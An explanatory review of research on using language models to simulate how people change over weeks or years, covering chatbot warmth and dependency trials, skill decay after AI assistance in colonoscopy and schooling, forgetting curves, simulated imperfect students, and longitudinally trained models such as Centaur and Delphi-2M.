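| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% in the lower left wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency formation. That figure covers users of all five versions, so it is not the share of people whom a warm chatbot harmed. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person had this profile, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies roughly 25% among users of the warm versions and 21% among users of the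 cold ones. When people discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot rather than policy with a cold one, there was one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 percentage points.

The profile is also less common than it would be by chance, because liking and wanting usually moved together. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%, so 28% would have shown both (0.411 × 0.682) if the two changes were independent.

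Some people will be in the wrong cell. Wanting has only four measurements per person, and with four equally spaced waves

uncertainty of a slope = noise in one rating / √5

If a person's rating varies randomly by 15 points from week to week, their estimated slope is uncertain by 6.7 points a week, far more than the average rise of 1.9. Distress that truly rose at the average rate would then appear to fall almost 40% of the time. The statistical model pulls extreme slopes towards the average, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more reliable than any individual label, since noise affects both groups.

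### What one conversation did not do

Several effects appeared only among people who used the chatbot for a month. The warm versions raised users' stated intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.3 points after a single session. They raised the belief that AI systems are conscious by 4.9 points, compared with 0.9. Warmth affected whether users said goodbye after a month but not after one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28% did so after one session.

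Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study, which they note rules out a causal comparison between the two. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be more inclined to get attached than people who sign up for one session.

The studies also differ in when participants answered the questions about future companionship and consciousness. Those in the long study answered in the same sitting as their twentieth conversation, while those in the short study answered a month after their only one. An effect that requires repeated conversations and one that appears after a single conversation but fades within a month could both produce these results. Researchers could distinguish them by giving some participants their only conversation on the last day.

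### Other trials, other answers

Every randomised group in Kirk's trial used a chatbot, so the trial can show the effect of warmth but not of chatbot use itself. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton, included a control group that played word games such as Wordle instead of chatting with Replika. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to the two groups and asked them to chat or play for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The Replika users reported more desire for company than the control group on days 7 and 14, but the difference was gone by day 21.

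Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group said they had continued playing, compared with 22% of the Replika group who said they had continued chatting. Six of the 65 Replika users who answered were still chatting at that point, and 26 of the 65 players were still playing. By this measure, word games such as Wordle were more habit-forming than Replika.

The two trials may both be right. Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness and intentions, and their participants couldn't return to the chatbot because it no longer existed. Guingrich and Graziano asked what people had done. Someone can be sad that a chatbot is gone and still not open the app again. The Princeton trial was also small, with 155 people, so it had the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The effects on social health in Kirk's trial were probably no larger than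 0.1. The Princeton trial's null results on loneliness are therefore weak evidence of no effect, but the gap between 62% and 22% is too big to put down to chance.

The largest trial besides Kirk's is another reason for caution, because its reported results changed when the paper was revised. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some heard a neutral voice and some an engaging one, and their conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. The March 2025 version reported that voice and topic affected outcomes such as emotional dependence. The abstract of the revised version, now titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no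 significant effects of the experimental conditions.

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the fall could have had other causes. People who used it longer were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer use made them so.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot for emotional conversations over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependence did not. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, seven times in three weeks. Over time, participants found it less attractive and told it less about themselves. In Kirk's trial, people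 who discussed personal matters became more willing to confide than those who debated policy.

Much less is known about longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and invited them back about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 people returned, and a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but the correction relies on assumptions about the 743 people who did not return. The users had also chosen their own level of use.

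Human studies provide fairly good evidence that a chatbot's very warm manner loses part of its appeal within a month. They provide weak evidence on whether chatbots create dependence, and almost no evidence on what happens after the first month. A simulation that predicted strong dependence by week 4 would agree with some of these studies and contradict others.

### What a simulation would have to reproduce

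No published study appears to have simulated one of these trials, or weeks of companion use of any kind. Doing so would require simulated users and a chatbot whose warmth stays constant. Kirk and colleagues have released their code, so the chatbot already exists. The table lists what the simulated users would have to get right, roughly from easiest to hardest, judging by how simulations have done on other tasks.

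| Pattern | Result in people | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | Warm versions 11 points more engaging | An effect at one point in time |
| Best strength | Appeal peaks at 0.5 and is lower at 1 | Knowing when warmth becomes too much |
| Narrowing gap | −0.17 and +0.19 points a session | Two small slopes of the right size |
| Diverging answers | Distress up, engagingness and understanding down for warm versions | Answers that don't all follow one mood |
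| Missing effects | No benefit to health, almost none from memory | Predicting nothing where a story suggests something |
| Individuals | 23.0% want more while liking less | The right people, not just the right share |
| Actions | 44% say goodbye; 22% return to Replika, 62% to word games | Behaviour, not opinions |

Current models could probably predict the first row, since simulated survey experiments usually get the direction of an effect right. The size of an effect matters more when it changes over time. If a simulation got the 11 points in session 1 exactly right but doubled both slopes, the warm chatbot's lead would fall by 13.7 points, and by session 20 the cold chatbot would be 2.7 points more engaging. That would reverse the conclusion, even though doubling is a modest error for simulated experiments, where effects have come out five or eight times too large.

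Diverging answers are hard to simulate for a related reason. Simulated people are too consistent, so one who finds the chatbot duller by week 4 will tend to miss it less too. A simulation that overstates the link between liking and wanting would put very few people in the lower left cell of the profile table, where liking fell and wanting rose. One that got both trends right but treated them as unrelated would put 28% there, which is too many. Reproducing the true figure requires a moderate link.

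The absence of an effect may be even harder to simulate. Giving the chatbot memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it. They did notice the memory, rating the chatbot 84 with it and 33 without it on a 0 to 100 scale for whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations. A simulation could miss this lack of effect, because a simulated participant who reads in the transcript that the chatbot remembered her mother's operation has every reason to report being touched.

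Predicting individuals requires predicting how each person changes over time, and simulations of employees were close to chance at predicting their reactions to their days. Four ratings are also too noisy for any simulation to match all the human labels. A fairer target would be the average slopes of groups that researchers can identify in advance, such as the third of Kirk's participants who had used AI for company in the year before the trial.

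### Why a simulated month may go wrong

Whichever theory of wanting is right, repeated warm greetings change the brain that responds to them. For a simulated user, repetition only makes the transcript longer, and the model has to infer from it how a person would feel by the twentieth greeting.

A model would base that judgement largely on what people have written about boredom and attachment, and people tend to write about the dramatic cases. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by somebody who had relied on one AI companion for more than a year and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the user grieved and gave it up entirely. A model can draw on plenty of such stories, but few people post that their chatbot has become 3 points less engaging over four weeks. Even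 fewer post that they have come to like a dull one more, although that change accounted for more than half of the narrowing in Kirk's trial. A model that has learned from the dramatic cases may therefore predict obsession or disgust for users who mostly felt a mild shift.

Chatbots' agreeableness could also distort the ratings. If a simulated user inflates every rating by the same amount, the excess would cancel out when the researcher subtracts the cold version's rating from the warm version's, unless a rating hits the top of the scale. If people would rate the two versions 70 and 59 out of 100, and the model adds 35 points to each, the scores become 100 and 94, and the gap shrinks from 11 points to 6. The Friday questions are at risk too, because they ask how far participants agree with statements such as feeling sad or feeling understood. A model that tends to agree will score high on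 both, while in people one rose and the other fell.

A simulation can also get the right answer because the result was in the model's training data. The abstract of Kirk's paper describes falling appeal and growing attachment, so a model trained after December 2025 could reproduce both trends without simulating anyone. Recall can also reproduce a mistake. *The User-In-Context Framework* (July 2026) still cites Fang's trial as evidence that voice and topic influenced emotional dependence, months after the revision reported no such effects. A simulation that "confirmed" those effects might only be repeating the first version of Fang's paper and work that cites it.

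### Predicting the curve without undergoing it

A model might forecast habituation from training data about other people and other pleasures, even though it has no reward system that habituates. Similarly, a doctor can predict how a patient's tolerance to a painkiller will grow without taking the drug. The model's lack of a reward system would matter only if it led to wrong forecasts, which a test can show.

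If the reply is right, though, it undercuts the case for simulating the month at all. A model that can predict the curve could be asked directly how 2,000 British adults' ratings of two chatbots will change over twenty sessions. Simulating some 40,000 conversations is worthwhile only if it predicts the ratings better than that single forecast. A test should therefore compare the simulation with the direct forecast, with the assumption that nobody changes, and with the rule that moves everyone partway towards the average.

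Researchers could run a first version now, using a model whose training data ended before December 2025. This would rule out recall of Kirk's results, though not of earlier studies. The model would receive each participant's sign-up answers and first week of ratings, and predict the rest. Predicting the average curves would be a less telling test than predicting the slopes of people who started with similar scores, or the jump in distress in the last week, which depends on participants knowing that the end is near.

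Success there would not show that the model can predict something new, so a second version would change the trial in a way that no published paper covers. A new group would use the warm chatbot for two weeks, stop for two, and then start again. If the decline in appeal is habituation, the ratings should recover after the break, at least for a few sessions. If people have decided that the chatbot is shallow, the ratings should resume where they left off. The researchers would register the model's predictions, for the averages and for each person, before the first participant logs on. The model could not predict the effect of the break by copying the curve from Kirk's trial, because nobody in that trial was away from the chatbot for longer than a weekend or an occasional missed session.

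## Skill decay: why a model that knows the answer is a poor stand-in for someone losing it

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It has become a practical worry now that doctors, pilots and students leave part of their work to software. Researchers measure it by letting people use the software for weeks or months, then taking it away and seeing how well they manage without it.

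### Fewer growths found on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. One measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) tracks this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI software near the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

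The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had plenty of skill to lose, with an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, the season and the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination stayed level, but these are so rare that the study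 could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice may not be the reason. The doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations in the analysis without AI, so they were still practising unaided on nearly half their patients. A change of habit seems more likely. A doctor who is used to AI drawing a box around each growth may search less carefully when working without it. The distinction would matter for predicting what happens next, because a habit might reverse within days, while a lost skill would need retraining.

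A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of a similar system, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
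|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The bottom row rises from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly because some doctors with low rates did very few of the later examinations. In a statistical model that adjusted for this, there was almost no change.

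The two studies may not contradict each other. If the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas, a count of larger polyps wouldn't show it. The Norwegian doctors also gave up the software completely, and most then did dozens of unaided examinations or more, so the average could have hidden a brief dip. The experienced ones found no more with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, also calls that study's results reassuring. The evidence that AI makes endoscopists worse is weaker than the Polish result alone suggests.

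### Students who had less to lose

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied a different problem in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, although people often cite the two together. In their field experiment, nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. According to the website Live in the Future, practice scores were 48% higher than the control group's with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor.

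The students then took an exam without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who never had access. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

The 17% is a gap between groups, not a fall from the students' own earlier scores. Suppose every student would have scored 30 before the sessions, and ordinary practice raises that to 50. The GPT Base students, scoring 17% lower, would get 41.5. They would have gained 11.5 points instead of 20, without forgetting anything. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the degradation of competences a person had already acquired. By that definition, the Turkish experiment is evidence of students failing to acquire a skill. It has the stronger design of the two because it compared randomly assigned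 groups, but it can't show how fast anyone loses a skill they have.

Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The harm appeared only in the exam, so a simulation that perfectly reproduced their questionnaire answers would have missed it.

### A forgetting curve over twelve months

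Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first forgetting curves in 1885, after testing his own memory. Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *PACE*, use a modern version in a system that plans the training of 9-1-1 emergency call-takers:

mastery after a gap = mastery before the gap × (1 + *κ* × length of gap)^(−*ψ*)

Mastery runs from 0 to 1, and the gap is the time since the trainee last practised the skill. The exponent *ψ* (psi) is the trainee's own forgetting rate, and the constant *κ* (kappa) sets the timescale of forgetting. This is called a power law because the gap is part of a base raised to a power. Forgetting slows down as the gap gets longer. Chen, Zhang and Ma estimate *ψ* by retesting trainees on skills they had mastered, after different gaps.

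Suppose Carla finishes her training with a mastery of 0.90 and then answers no calls. With *κ* = 1 per month and *ψ* = 0.3, her mastery after three months is 0.90 × 4^(−0.3) = 0.90 × 0.66 = 0.59. The table compares this curve with exponential decay, which removes the same share of her remaining mastery every month. Both curves give the same mastery after one month.

| Months without practice | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
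|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

On the power law, Carla loses 17 points of mastery in the first month and only about 8 between months six and twelve. A researcher who tested her at the start and after a month couldn't tell which curve she was on. By the end of the year, she would still handle a good share of her calls properly if she were on the power law, but would be close to useless if she were on the other curve.

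### Acting out a gap in knowledge

Suppose a researcher wants to simulate Carla at month three. The researcher can state in the prompt that she last answered an emergency call three months ago, but the model can still recite the whole protocol. To simulate her accurately, it has to get about 41% of the steps wrong, and they have to be the steps that an out-of-practice call-taker would get wrong. The model hasn't forgotten any of the protocol, so there is no actual memory loss to determine which steps those are.

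Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, tested how well prompts can switch off particular skills. They distinguish this from forgetting a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, which a model either states or doesn't. A skill such as adding fractions covers many related problems, and a pupil who is weak at it will still solve some of them.

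The researchers gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o school mathematics questions with four options each. The prompt listed which skills the simulated pupil had kept and which the pupil had forgotten. The researchers scored each kept skill as 1 and each forgotten skill as 0, then measured the typical distance between this requested profile and the observed accuracy. With instructions alone or examples alone, the distance was 0.46 to 0.59. Combining the two reduced it to 0.08 for fourth-grade questions and 0.12 for fifth-grade ones.

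Claude's accuracy on fourth-grade fractions fell to 0.00 when the prompt called that skill forgotten. Somebody who had forgotten fractions and guessed would get 25% right. Getting none right takes either a misconception that leads to a wrong option every time or enough knowledge to recognise the right answer and avoid it. Avoidance is the likelier explanation, because the benchmark doesn't model misconceptions and the prompts asked for consistent mistakes. The scoring also favours avoidance, since a simulated pupil who guesses misses the target by 0.25 and one who avoids every right answer hits it exactly. The simulation may still work for a teacher who wants to practise on a pupil with a known weakness.

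Apartsin and colleagues acknowledge that treating each skill as fully kept or fully forgotten is too simple. Carla's skills at month three are somewhere in between. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what makes an error realistic. One of the paper's sample questions is 3/4 + 1/8, with the options 7/8, 5/8, 1/2 and 3/8. A pupil who adds the numerators and denominators separately gets 4/12, which isn't an option.

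The three models could usually suppress one skill without much effect on the others, which the researchers count as a strength. When a real person lacks a skill, the effects may spread further. When Chen, Zhang and Ma removed single skills from a map of the call-taking procedure, each removal cut off an average of 11% of the later checkpoints and made 49% of complete calls fail. For instance, a call-taker who can't establish whether a patient is conscious can't choose the right instructions for a choking or an overdose either. It would be unusual for a real call-taker to forget that one check and do everything else perfectly, as a simulated one might.

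### Removing the knowledge instead

Researchers can also change the model itself. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) retrained a model to suppress chosen knowledge, a method called machine unlearning. They wanted a simulated beginner for human students to teach, and models that only play beginners tend to slip back into expert explanations.

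The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python. They set aside up to half of the questions from the 16 most common topics and retrained the model to favour plausible wrong answers to them. They then tested it on other questions about the same topics. When 10% of the questions were set aside, accuracy was about 0.75. From 40% upwards, it was below 0.5. The unmodified model stayed near 0.85 throughout, and the pattern held over five repetitions with different random seeds.

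The retrained model doesn't have to role-play ignorance, and some of its errors are lifelike. For example, Python has a command that links an error to the earlier one behind it, so programmers can trace the cause. The model wrote that the command hides the earlier error from intruders, a mistake a confident beginner might make. After some guidance from a larger model and further retraining, it gave the correct explanation.

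Training a model towards wrong answers may teach it misconceptions without erasing what it knew, and its test accuracy would fall in either case. Song and colleagues state in their abstract that unlearning gives more novice-like responses than prompting does, but they list comparing the two as future work. They were also simulating a beginner, whereas an expert who is out of practice usually remembers how the parts of a subject fit together and relearns the details quickly. The retrained model recovered only part of what it had lost, and it recovered more slowly and less fully when they had removed more.

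### A dial without a clock

The strength of the removal depends on the share of questions, and no share corresponds to three months without practice. To simulate someone at month three, a researcher would first need to know how accurate people are at that point, and could then adjust the share until the model matched. If people's accuracy falls to 0.6, some share between 10% and 40% will probably reproduce it. But the 0.6 has to be measured in people who have gone three months without practice, and the simulation adds nothing except perhaps the wording of the mistakes.

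Endoscopy raises a further problem, because much of the skill is in the hands and eyes. The doctor has to steer a flexible tube round the bends of the bowel and notice a small, flat growth while the picture is moving. A language model has no manual skill to lose. Researchers could show colonoscopy videos to a model that accepts images and weaken its performance, but it would then miss whatever is hard for that model, and there is no reason to expect those to be the same growths that a doctor whose attention has slackened would miss.

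### Four skills and one equation

If neither prompts nor retraining can supply the timing, an equation outside the language model could. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose one for people who hand tasks to AI:

change in capability = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

Here *H* is a person's capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks the person delegates. The first part is learning, which happens at rate *α* and only on tasks the person still does. The small number *ε* (0.01) allows someone with no capability to start learning again. The second part is forgetting, at rate *β*. A companion equation raises *D* when the AI is more capable than the person, so people who lose capability delegate more and then lose more of it.

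Park, Kim and Han took the forgetting rate for each of four skills from a human study:

*β* = −ln(1 − decline) / duration

The Polish endoscopists' detection fell by about 21% of its original level. With the duration set at 12 weeks, *β* = −ln(0.79) / 12 = 0.020 a week. The last column converts the rates to months where possible.

| Skill | Decline | Duration | Fitted *β* | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
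| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | no fixed calendar time |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 0.085 |
| Finding one's way (GPS users) | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 0.010 |
| Flying (airline pilots) | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 0.002 |

The paper reports that the fitted values, from 0.002 to 0.047, span a factor of about 25, but that factor comes from dividing a rate per session by a rate per month. When both rates are per month, the rate for colonoscopy alone is about 43 times the rate for flying.

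The inputs are less reliable than they look in the table. The 17% for mathematics measures what students failed to learn, so it belongs in the learning part of the equation. The 22.4% for colonoscopy is an average over the three months after the software arrived. If that average reflects about six weeks of exposure, the rate doubles. The researchers inferred the 30% for navigation from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. The 38% for flying is the share of pilots who failed tests of situational awareness, which the researchers treat as a 38% loss of capability.

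Each curve fits its data point perfectly because it has one adjustable rate and one result to match. If detection in Poland had fallen by half, *β* would have been 0.058 and the fit would have been just as good. Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that such estimates have zero degrees of freedom, meaning that no data are left to test the equation. They also fitted the equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using three parameters and 102 data points. This fit was close, and with so many more data points than parameters, it could have failed. But it uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and much else changed in schools over those years.

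They predict from simulations with the equation that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert level, and that one AI-free working day a week would leave people with almost twice the capability they would otherwise have. They call the threshold a hypothesis that longitudinal studies still need to test.

### The rate has to come from somewhere

Suppose a hospital is about to introduce a new AI tool and wants to know how well its doctors will work without it after a year of using it. A simulation needs a value of *β* for that tool and that skill. If the hospital has to follow its doctors for a year to find that value, the simulation saves no time. The equation for Asha's attachment had the same problem, because it needed her finished trajectory.

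The hospital could instead measure for three months and extrapolate, but the Polish figures show how imprecise the result would be. The fall of 6 points could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5, which puts *β* between 0.005 and 0.038 a week. If decay is exponential from a starting rate of 28.4%, detection after a year would be about 10%, with a plausible range from under 4% to 22%. But if forgetting slows down, as in a power law, or if the doctors have only picked up a bad habit whose effect soon levels off, detection may never fall to 10%.

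Borrowing a rate of decline from another study would avoid the wait, provided that rates carry over between settings. Colonoscopy should be an easy case, because the Norwegian trial had the same task as the Polish study, a similar tool and similarly experienced doctors. At the Polish rate, 12 weeks with the software would have reduced the experienced Norwegians' detection from 28.3% to 22.4%. They finished at 27.2%, and the low end of the uncertainty range was about 23%. The borrowed rate therefore predicted much too large a drop, though the different polyp counts make this a rough test.

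For a new skill, the choice of decay rate is much wider. After a year of use, a rate of 0.002 a month leaves a person with 98% of the original capability, and a rate of 0.085 leaves 36%. A language model trained on the research on skill retention might suggest a sensible value in between, but that value would still be a guess about which old skill the new one resembles.

An equation with a borrowed or assumed forgetting rate can still help compare training plans. A real 9-1-1 training course takes six to eight weeks, so Chen, Zhang and Ma tested their planning system on simulated trainees with forgetting rates set in advance. The system brought these trainees to competence 19.5% faster than the best rival systems. This result can help in choosing between timetables if real trainees forget in roughly the same way as the simulated ones, but it provides no evidence about how fast real trainees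 forget.

Researchers could test whether rates carry over by using human studies that are already finished. Psychologists have measured retention for many skills, and Park, Kim and Han cite a 1998 review that pooled such results. A team could leave out one skill at a time, predict its decay from features known in advance (whether it is mainly physical or mental, how long people trained, how often they still practise) and compare the prediction with the measured curve. If the predictions were good, a hospital could estimate the rate for a new tool before any of its doctors had used it. The four rates in the table are far too few for such a test.

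## Training models on records of people followed over time

Finished studies of old skills can help predict how a new one decays. More ambitiously, researchers with complete records of how thousands of people changed over time can train a model directly on those records. This is the strongest reply to the failures of prompted simulations, because the model can base its predictions on how a month changed other people rather than on guesswork.

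### Learning from dated histories

Each training example is one person's history, with dates or ages attached, and the target is what that person did or experienced next. For Asha, the history might be attachment scores of 20, 35 and 45 in the first three weeks, and the target would be her score of 60 in week 4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the 60 a higher probability, then repeats this for the next person. After enough people, the model may learn that scores that rise early tend to keep rising. The equation for Asha's attachment required the level she was heading for, which nobody could know at wave 1. A model trained this way can estimate that level from other people's completed trajectories.

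Kolluri and colleagues trained models on short experiments, and Park and colleagues trained one on participants' own interviews and answers. Models trained on such data learn what people say on one occasion, but they need records of the same people over time to learn how people change.

Even then, the model learns to forecast what will probably happen to someone with a given history. A trial measures the effect of intervening, which can be very different. Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on loneliness. On a loneliness scale, lonely people score 60 and sociable people score 30, whether they use it or not. If 50 of 100 lonely people use it and 10 of 100 sociable people do, users average 55 and everyone else averages about 41. A model trained on these records would correctly forecast 55 for a typical new user. But it would be wrong to read the 14-point difference as the chatbot's effect,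 since it arises only because lonely people are more likely to use the chatbot.

Dated histories reduce this problem. If the record shows how lonely people were before they started, the model can compare users with similar non-users. But the model can't adjust for anything the record leaves out, such as a break-up that no questionnaire covered. Training on randomised trials avoids the problem, but only for the treatments those trials tested.

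### Centaur: ten million choices, one session at a time

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, which was trained on data from 160 psychological experiments, converted to text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as picking between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights equal to 0.15% of the model's size. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

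They scored it by the probability it gave to the choice each person made. The table converts their averages into typical probabilities. The cognitive models are equations that psychologists wrote for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
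| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the other models in every row, including the tasks it had not trained on. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on more new tasks from Psych-201, a larger successor dataset. It again predicted people better than it had before training (*d* = 0.28). They also found that adding details such as age, education and questionnaire answers to various models' prompts made almost no difference to predictions about individuals.

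Each record in both datasets covers one participant's session. Centaur's training data therefore shows how people learn within a session, but not what they do when they return the following week. Researchers have likewise used Centaur to simulate single sessions. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants in each of fifty experiments, with about 96 choices each, and reports that theories developed on such data can also hold for humans.

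### Predicting the next choice and generating all of them

Several critics dispute that Centaur explains the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That may be a fair complaint about a theory, but a researcher who wants to skip a long study needs a correct forecast, even if the model doesn't explain the mind.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) make a more damaging criticism for this purpose in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, which distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole sequence of choices. Suppose Ben plays two slot machines 100 times, choosing the left one 55 times in a row and then the right one 45 times. A rule that always predicts he will repeat his previous choice is right for 98 of his last 99 choices. But if the same rule generates the whole sequence from Ben's first choice,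 it picks the left machine all 100 times.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the two swapped without warning. Centaur had been better than Llama at predicting choices in this game that were generated by a standard equation for learning, not by people. But when it played on its own, it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched. It also made far more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that was not in its training.

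The evidence on a third task conflicts. In this task, people explore more when they know they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar number of points (54.1 compared with 52.8). Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of choices left the way people do. Different patterns of choices can produce similar average earnings, but that doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about exploration.

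In a four-week study, a model that predicts people's week 4 answers from their real answers in weeks 1 to 3 saves only the last week. To save the whole month, the model has to start from week 1 and feed its own predictions back in, and Centaur did worse when run this way.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, raise a different doubt, about how much Centaur relies on the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it did so on two. Its predictions were worse than with the original text in every case, so it does use the instructions. But part of its success seems to come from regularities in the choices, such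 as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Those regularities are good evidence of what someone will do next in a familiar task, but they are less help in predicting how people will respond to something new, which the model can learn about only from a description.

Like the simulated students and call-takers of the previous section, Centaur can also be more capable than the people it simulates. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) describes critics who found that it could recall far more digits than people can, so training on millions of human choices had apparently not given it human memory limits.

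### Twenty years of diagnoses

Medicine has the long records that psychology mostly lacks. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M on the health histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research project. Each history lists a person's diagnoses and the age at which each first appeared, plus sex, body weight, smoking and drinking. Delphi-2M has the same basic design as a language model, but its vocabulary consists of about 1,250 diseases and other health facts instead of words. It has 2.2 million weights, compared with Centaur's 70 billion.

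The researchers built time into the model. An ordinary language model processes words in order, with no gaps between them, whereas Delphi-2M receives the age at each event. It then estimates a rate for every disease and for death, from which it follows that

chance that disease *i* comes next = rate of *i* / sum of all rates

average wait until the next event = 1 / sum of all rates

If Carla's rate for diabetes is 0.02 a year and her rates for everything else add up to 0.18, her next diagnosis will come after five years on average, with a 10% chance that it is diabetes. The model can use these rates to draw an event and a date at random, add them to her history, and repeat until it has generated the rest of her life. The researchers also scattered "no event" entries through the training histories, about one every five years, so that a person's predicted risks keep changing with age even when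 they stay healthy. By contrast, a month without events changed nothing in the simulated town's memory system.

To test long forecasts, Shmatko and colleagues gave the model records up to age 60 for some 63,000 people whom they had kept out of training, and generated one future for each person. Across the group, the predicted disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. Forecasts for individuals were only slightly better than predictions from age and sex alone. In the first simulated year, about 17% of the model's predicted diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13% for the simpler method. After twenty years the model's figure was below 14%, so most of its advantage had gone.

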